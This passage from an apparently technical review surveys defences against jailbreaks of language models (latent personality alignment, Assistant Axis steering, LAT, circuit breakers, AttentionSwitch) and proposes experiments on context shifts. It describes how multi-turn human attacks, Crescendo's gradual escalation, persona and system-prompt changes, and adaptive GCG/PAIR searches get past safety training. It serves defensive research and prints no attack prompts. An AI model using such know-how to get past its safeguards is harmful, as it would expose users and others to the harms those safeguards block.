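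Steering experiments also count against a simple link between good traits and refusal. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested a highly conscientious and agreeable persona on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time when a prompt described the persona, but 81.8% of the time when the model's activations were steered towards the same traits, with a similar effect on its ordinary manner. The conscientiousness direction, which LPA tries to strengthen, pointed further away from refusal than that of any other trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering Qwen2.5-7B towards compassion lowered attack success only from 25.3% to 24.1%.

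LPA trains the weights rather than steering the model at inference time, so these results don't refute it. But they make one explanation for why LPA works less likely, namely that good character and refusal lie in the same direction. Neither LPA paper measured whether they do, though the July paper proposes comparing the direction LPA learns with the refusal direction. The two papers also didn't test many-shot prompts, multi-turn attacks or persona jailbreaks, even though the method is based on the idea that attacks bring out a different persona.

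### Training against displacement from the Assistant region

Conscientiousness and calm, two of the qualities LPA trains, are also at the Assistant end of the range of traits that Lu and colleagues mapped. A more direct approach would be to push the model away from the Assistant along the axis they measured and train it to give safe answers in that state. They call for training that anchors a model more firmly to its persona, but they did not try this, and searches of arXiv up to November 2026 found no study that did. The procedure below therefore combines published components, and nobody has shown that the combination works.

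Let $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ be the Assistant Axis at a given layer, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the Assistant. During the forward pass, the developer would subtract a multiple of it from each activation,

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - c\,\hat{\mathbf{v}},$$

and train on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x_{\text{harm}};\, c) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{help}} \mid x_{\text{harmless}};\, c) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

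The $c$ after the semicolon means the model computes the probability with the displacement in place. The first term trains the model to answer harmful requests safely while displaced, and the second trains it to keep answering harmless ones. The third keeps its replies in ordinary, unperturbed conversations close to the original model's.

The developer would base the size of $c$ on the measured drift. If the default Assistant's activations scored 10 along the axis and persona jailbreaks typically lowered them to 4, the developer could draw $c$ at random between 0 and 6. Much larger values would be counterproductive. When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the Assistant, the models took on other roles more fully, but stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical speech, which is a poor guide to how models behave under real attacks.

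The axis would need regular updates, as in ReFAT, because training changes the activations. Generating hundreds of thousands of role-playing answers for each update would be impractical, so the developer could store a small set of answers and run the current model over them, much as Lu and colleagues did to find the axis in a model without chat training. Since the axis comes from activations during replies, the subtraction should probably cover the reply as well as the request.

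The part of each layer that supplies the direction may also matter. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) estimated refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Adding a direction estimated from the attention output to the activations reduced jailbreaks, while adding one estimated from the residual stream made the text degenerate. The Assistant Axis comes from the residual stream and steers models successfully, so the same problem may not arise, but a developer could easily try directions from both sources.

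The closest published method is preventative steering, which adds a trait's direction to the activations while fine-tuning on text that displays the trait. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning shifts the weights less toward it, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects refusal. With a hallucination direction, increasing the steering strength from zero to its maximum lowered attack success on HarmBench from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. With a sycophancy direction, the same increase lowered attack success from 20% to 14% in Qwen but raised it from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama.

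Pushing a model along a persona direction during training can therefore greatly change refusal, in ways that are hard to predict from the trait. The fine-tuning data weakened refusal on its own, so much of the hallucination direction's effect may only have been to offset that damage. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

### The case for using the Assistant Axis

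The main reason to choose this direction is that the perturbation would match a displacement researchers have seen in therapy-like conversations and persona jailbreaks. Training on single requests with activations displaced in this way might therefore protect the model in long conversations without requiring transcripts of them. Results from activation capping also suggest that the displacement contributes to harmful behavior.

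Unlike capping, this training would still let the model play characters, because it would move the boundary of the refusal region without changing the displacement. It would need no search, so each step would take about as much compute as a step of ReFAT.

### What a single axis would miss

Capping reduced persona jailbreaks but did not stop them, so the axis does not fully explain even the attacks it fits best. A many-shot jailbreak may not move the model along the axis at all. ReFAT's failures in Italian and dialect show that a model can resist the perturbation it was trained on and still fail when a prompt changes something else.

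The axis also doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones, such as the angel and the demon. The difference between them lies in other directions, so subtracting $c\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ would never expose the model to it. In the worst case, the model would learn to be wary of both.

That would harm legitimate role-play, because playing a ghost for a novelist or a pirate in a language lesson also takes the model out of the Assistant region. The second term in the loss is meant to prevent this, but it would work only if the harmless data included sensitive questions answered in character, such as a fictional detective explaining how a poison kills.

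A fixed direction has another weakness that a search avoids. Because the same direction is subtracted every time, the model might learn to detect and correct for that exact offset without becoming more robust to the messier shifts that real prompts cause. Varying $c$ and the choice of layers would make this harder but would not rule it out.

The direction depends on how researchers construct it. Yoo and colleagues built a similar vector for Qwen3-32B using only five roles from the far end of the axis, and its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.831. The vector's length also varied with language, averaging 17.5 in languages with plenty of text and 8.9 in those with the least. Relative to the gap between the Assistant and other characters, a displacement sized for English could therefore be about twice as large in a language such as Swahili.

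As a compromise, LAT could search only the leading persona components instead of the whole activation space. If the difference between an angel and a demon lies among those components, the search could find it while staying close to states that real characters produce. This would bring back the extra compute that the search requires, and it would still miss many-shot attacks that work without changing the persona.

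Any trial of these ideas should include a control trained with a random direction of the same length. In the LPA experiments, even shuffled answers eventually lowered attack success, so a drop after training along the Assistant Axis would not by itself show that the axis mattered.

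## Tests on context shifts absent from training

Developers usually test a defence in the kind of context it was trained on, even when the requests or characters are new. PIA, for example, was tested on unfamiliar personas. Zhou and colleagues went further and tested ARCF on attacks without example dialogues, where it helped only modestly. A harder test is to train a model to refuse in single exchanges and then have people attack it over a whole conversation.

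### Human testers against latent adversarial training

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, ran this test on several defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The testers had experience attacking models and used a chat window, with no access to the models' internals. Up to three testers could try each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. A human reviewer and GPT-4o both had to confirm each success.

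The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, all of which put the whole attack into one message. The table gives success rates in percent. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of the six attacks worked.

| Defence | Human testers | Any automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 |
| DeRTa (practises refusing partway through a reply) | 87.9 | 68.3 |

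Circuit breakers and LAT look about equally strong against the automated attacks, but human attackers broke the LAT model far more often than the circuit-breaker model. They also succeeded 70.4% of the time against CYGNET, a closed model with circuit breakers. CYGNET's developers had reported no successes for similar automated attacks.

Some of the automated attacks were adaptive, meaning they searched for prompts against the defended models themselves. They still missed weaknesses that appeared in conversation, and 91.6% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. An adaptive attack that searches only one kind of context can therefore make a model seem safer than it is.

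Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly. The testers had several turns, could change the model's sampling temperature, and could learn from each refusal, and the study does not separate the effects of these advantages. The 75.4% shows that LAT left the model easy to jailbreak in conversation, but the study reports no human success rate for the undefended Llama 3, so it does not show how much LAT helped.

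The testers' comments give a rough idea of how hard the LAT model was to break. One found it only marginally harder than ordinary Llama 3, while others called it one of the hardest models they had attacked. One tester switched approaches after the model, to their surprise, almost completely resisted a trick that had worked well on CYGNET. Some also found it hard to bring the model back to harmless subjects after it had refused something harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues tested harmless requests one at a time, so they could not have seen this kind of over-refusal.

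### How a conversation hides the harm in a reply

A year later, in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used an automated attacker to find the same weakness in circuit breakers. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without circuit breakers using Crescendo, which escalates a conversation gradually. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt.

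Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers. With at most 200 attempts per model, that difference is barely larger than chance could produce. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks absent from training, so the protection carried over well to new single-turn attacks but poorly to conversations. The protection also varied by goal. Crescendo's success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another.

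Circuit breakers are meant to work against any attack. This rests on the assumption that the same harmful words produce similar activations in any conversation, which Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

One experiment used five jailbreak conversations that had succeeded against the circuit-breaker model, with the final harmful reply kept word for word and only the amount of preceding conversation varied. With $k = 1$ the model read only the last user message and the reply, with $k = 2$ it also read the exchange before that, and so on back to the start. Because the reply was the same, any change in the model's activations on it came from the history.

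To measure the change, they trained a small neural network to tell harmful replies from harmless ones by the activation of each token. Its training data were 2,400 single exchanges of each kind, taken from the sets used to train the circuit breakers. The result for each $k$ is the share of the reply's tokens that the classifier calls harmful:

$$s(k) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{classifier}(\mathbf{h}_t^{(k)}) = \text{harmful}\big],$$

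where $r$ is the reply and $\mathbf{h}_t^{(k)}$ is the activation of token $t$ when the model has read the last $k$ exchanges. If a reply has 200 tokens and the classifier flags 150 of them at $k=1$ and 40 at $k=4$, the share falls from 75% to 20%.

In both models the share tended to fall as the history grew, and in four of the five conversations most of the drop came with the first added exchange. With the full history, the harmful reply looked more like the harmless training replies than like the harmful ones. This explains how circuit breakers can fail, since their training scrambles activations like those of harmful replies in single exchanges, but the same words have different activations late in a conversation.

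The classifier uses all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, which avoids the main weakness of two-dimensional plots: they can omit most of the variance. In the original model, the first two principal components captured only 6.7% of it.

### Which part of the conversation matters

Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the whole conversation into a single user message, without the markers that show which text came from the assistant, and got almost identical results. The model apparently didn't treat its own earlier replies differently from other text. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that relabelling the turns of a many-shot prompt doesn't change its slope.

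Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others. Replacing the whole history with a plain statement of the harmful goal made the final reply look much more harmful every time. The researchers conclude that Crescendo works because no single message states the harmful goal, so the model never leaves the benign region.

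That last comparison both removes the conversation and adds an explicit harmful request. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers could have kept the conversation and ended it with the explicit request, as Yan and colleagues do in their tree search. If the reply still looked benign, the conversation history would be hiding the harm. If it looked harmful again, the attack would depend on never stating the request, and a context shift in the strict sense would be less dangerous than Crescendo.

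The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may also be responding to something other than harm. It was trained on single exchanges, so any reply that follows a conversation falls outside its training data. Placing a harmless conversation of the same length before the same harmful reply would show how much of the drop comes from having any history. All five conversations were successful attacks, so the study can't show whether failed attacks move the activations less. Zhou and colleagues had found that a harmful history could move a request's activations in GPT-oss-20B without making the model comply.

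The weakness seems to come from the training data more than from the method. Lu, Liu and colleagues included conversations in the training data for their circuit breaker, and it stopped most multi-turn attacks on the same Llama model, though they used different versions of the attacks.

### Changing only the system prompt

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a context shift much smaller than a conversation. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, they kept each attack the same and changed only the system prompt. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They created five such states with short descriptions, one for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

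The researchers tested seven open chat models with 50 AdvBench requests and three attacks. The models had ordinary safety training and no special defence. The researchers prepared every attack against the model without a personality prompt, then replayed it with personality prompts. Without an attack, none of the models answered any of the harmful requests, with or without a personality prompt.

They sometimes had a large effect when combined with an attack. The table shows success rates in percent for LAA, an attack that refines a prompt using the model's output token probabilities.

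| Model | Default state | Lowest with a personality | Highest with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 10 | 58 |
| Llama-2-13B | 14 | 6 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88 | 72 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 38 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 90 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 94 | 98 |

The 58% for Llama-2-7B came from the conscientious personality prompt. Conscientiousness is one of the traits that latent personality alignment tries to strengthen. The same prompt raised PAIR's success rate on this model by only 4 points and did not raise AutoDAN's. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe across models and attacks.

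Across the three attacks, at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. This count is weak evidence that personality affects the success rate. With 50 requests, one extra success raises the rate by 2 percentage points, and the highest of five rates will often exceed the default by that much by chance. The large shifts in the two Llama 2 models are stronger evidence.

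Ordinary instructions can have the same effect. Park and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B with 15 role prompts that users had shared online. The LAA attack succeeded 14% of the time by default. A philosophy tutor prompt raised this rate by 50 percentage points, and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

The exact wording also matters. When GPT-4o paraphrased each personality prompt ten times, the traits stayed in the same order, and the trait explained about 74% of the variance in success rates. But the original agreeableness prompt lowered the rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%. A developer who tested only the original would have concluded that agreeableness makes this model safer.

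### How closely success follows an axis

Park and colleagues also looked for a direction in Llama-2-13B's activations that predicts whether LAA will succeed. They recorded the activation of the last token before the reply for all 50 requests in all six states, then fitted a logistic regression to separate successes from failures, using its weights as the direction. Given one success and one failure it had not seen, the classifier ranked the success higher about 97% of the time.

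A state's average position on the axis had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's success rate in that state. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only six states and a classifier that detects individual successes will give a higher average to states that contain more of them.

A better test is to apply the same axis to the 15 role prompts, which were not used to fit it. The correlation on these prompts was 0.61, so position on the axis accounts for about 37% of the variation between them. When the researchers fitted a new axis to the role prompts, the correlation was 0.85. Part of what the classifier learns therefore seems to be specific to one family of prompts.

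The paper calls the axis refusal-related, though the researchers derived it from attack outcomes rather than from Arditi and colleagues' comparison of harmful and harmless requests. They didn't move the activations along it, so they don't claim that it causes the change in refusal. The results fit the idea that a system prompt can bring a request closer to the edge of the refusal region, where a fixed attack is enough to push it out.

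The paper proposes a score to summarise how much a model's safety depends on its state, calculated as one minus twice the standard deviation of the attack success rates across states. Vicuna scores 0.977 out of 1 because attacks almost always succeed against it. Llama-2-7B, which resists the attack best in its default state, gets the lowest score, 0.600. The highest success rate in any state would be more useful to a developer.

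### Training on plain requests alone

The results so far suggest that a defence must train on each kind of context separately. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, report evidence against this. Their method leaves the model's weights frozen and adjusts some of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. It selects 20% of the heads and multiplies the output $\mathbf{o}$ of each one by a factor that depends on the current token:

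$$\hat{\mathbf{o}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{o}, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left[\ln 5 \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{\tilde{\mathbf{q}}^{\top}\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right].$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{q}}$ is the head's normalised query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and $d$ is the number of entries in that vector. Training selects the heads and fits $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ for each one. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, a head's output can shrink to a fifth of its original size or grow to five times that size, but its direction stays the same.

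The training set has only 30 examples: 15 harmful requests with refusals and 15 harmless ones with the model's original answers. In the standard version, the harmful examples are split equally among plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. The researchers also trained versions using only one of these three types, then tested every version on nine kinds of prompt. The table shows percentages averaged over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

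| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2 | 8.6 |
| All three kinds | 96.6 | 10.1 |
| Plain requests only | 96.4 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| GCG attacks only | 97.2 | 11.4 |

Before rounding, the figures in the second and third rows are 96.58% and 96.44%, so fifteen plain requests were about as useful as a mixture containing two kinds of jailbreak. Plain requests are one of the nine test categories, but leaving them out lowers the plain-request version's average only to 96.1%. That version rejected 94.4% of human-written jailbreaks, compared with 57.2% for the original models.

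This is real transfer, and it led to few extra refusals on XSTest. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples of all three kinds, the models refused 96.1% of the harmful prompts but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary instructions, compared with 97.7% with AttentionSwitch. Because AttentionSwitch can only turn existing attention heads up or down, it may have less capacity to memorise the training prompts and may have to strengthen a refusal mechanism that the model already has.

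The test covers a narrow range of contexts, however. Its nine categories are plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, PAIR and six attacks that search for strings of tokens: GCG, a version of GCG that works across several requests and models, AutoPrompt, PEZ, UAT and GBDA. These six differ mainly in how they find the string. The paper describes none of the nine categories as many-shot or multi-turn. Some human-written jailbreaks may use role play, but no category tests personas separately.

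The harmless questions also had no jailbreak-like framing, so a model that had learned to reject strangely worded prompts would have passed the test. AttentionSwitch shows that training on plain requests can protect a model against many single-message attacks. LAT and circuit breakers had also done well on such attacks before people tested them in multi-message conversations.

### Why replayed attacks overstate robustness

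The main AttentionSwitch test used a fixed set of attacks, so its results may overstate how well the defence works. In an invented example, 1,000 prompts work on the original model, and a tester has collected 100 of them. Training fixes 95 of the collected prompts but only 500 of the other 900. Attacks from the collection now succeed 5% of the time, but an attacker who can search for prompts could still find any of the 405 that work.

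Attacks found by searching against the defended model itself generally succeed more often than replayed ones. Obidov and colleagues measured the difference for GCG and PAIR, apparently on the version trained only on plain requests. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that the same five models did not reject.

| Attack | Original models | Defended, replayed attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
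|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| PAIR | 51.1 | 6.2 | 18.5 |

Searching again made GCG about two and a half times as successful as in the replayed test, and PAIR three times as successful. The defence still removed most of the original successes, so the replayed test correctly showed that it helped but overstated how much. The gap was widest for GCG on DeepSeek-7B, where the failure rate rose from 7.2% to 28.5%.

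The same problem affects Park and colleagues' lower figures. Every personality reduced LAA's success against the two Llama 3 models, but the attack had been tuned to the default state. The personality prompts may simply have disrupted that tuning, and an attacker who retuned the attack with the personality in place might do just as well as before. The increases in attack success don't have this weakness, since retuning could only make them larger.

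Replayed conversations are further from a real attack than replayed single prompts. Li, Han and colleagues published 537 of their testers' successful conversations as MHJ, the human-written test set on which ShallowDefend did worst. The public version leaves out the models' replies and many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a newly trained model is tested on a milder selection of subjects as well as a fixed script. The same testers could therefore probably make ShallowDefend fail more often in live conversations than it does on this set.

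### What developers report about current models

The experiments above used open models of modest size, so results for the largest commercial models must come mainly from their developers. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, but produced fewer failed and borderline replies on a new set about elections.

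These comparisons are weak evidence about training methods. Two releases can differ in data, size and every stage of training, so an improvement, or the lack of one, cannot be traced to a particular kind of safety example. The tests also change, which makes scores from different cards harder to compare. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new forms of attack.

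One result for Opus 5 comes closer to an experiment because it compares the same model under two conditions. In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The instructions are the likely cause, so the refusals of a 2026 model evidently still depend on its system prompt.

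### An experiment across context shifts

Ma and colleagues compared several training methods on one set of conversations. To test whether refusal carries over between contexts, researchers would instead need to apply one method to several kinds of context.

Researchers could train six versions of one open chat model. The first would train on single harmful requests, as a baseline. Four would train on the same requests and refusals, each in a different context: many-shot prompts, multi-turn conversations, personas or long harmless documents. The sixth would train on single requests with latent adversarial training (LAT). Every version would need the same number of updates and the same share of harmless examples, placed in the same kind of context as the harmful ones. Otherwise a version could do better because it had more data or had become more cautious.

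All six versions would then face all four context shifts. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attack success rate on shift $j$ after training on shift $i$, and let $A_{0j}$ be the rate for the baseline. The transfer from $i$ to $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{A_{0j} - A_{ij}}{A_{0j} - A_{jj}},$$

which compares the protection gained from training on $i$ with the protection from training on $j$ itself. Suppose persona attacks succeed 60% of the time against the baseline, 10% after persona training and 50% after many-shot training. The transfer from many-shot prompts to personas is then $10/50 = 0.2$. A value near 0 means that training only patched its own kind of context, and a value near 1 means that it protected the model just as well in the other.

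Researchers should test each shift at several strengths, because a defence may hold at 16 shots and fail at 200. Shots, turns and tokens have no common unit, so researchers could choose the strengths at which attacks on the original model succeed 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. A fourth strength should exceed anything in the training data. Park and colleagues' results also suggest repeating the tests under several ordinary system prompts and reporting the worst result along with the average.

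Two controls that use harmless material would make the results interpretable. Asking sensitive but harmless questions after the same examples, conversations and personas would show whether a version had learned to refuse because of the context itself. Making harmful requests after harmless material of the same length and format would separate the effect of an attack from that of any long history, which Bullwinkel and colleagues' study could not do. The researchers should compare versions only at similar rates of over-refusal, which they could match by, for example, adjusting the share of harmless training data, since refusing more often in general would also raise $T_{ij}$.

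Researchers could also measure how far the context displaces each request's activation, before and after training, to see whether training moved the boundary or reduced the displacement. If many-shot training reduced the displacement only for many-shot prompts, that would explain poor transfer to other contexts.

The fixed tests would be feasible for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Six versions with three training runs each make 18 models. Four shifts at four strengths, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests at each, need 6,400 final replies per model. The total is about 115,000, fewer than the 330,000 role-playing answers Lu and colleagues generated for each model they mapped. Live conversations would need several replies per test. Adaptive attacks would take far more compute than everything else, so a team with limited compute could run them only against versions that had resisted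 the fixed attacks.
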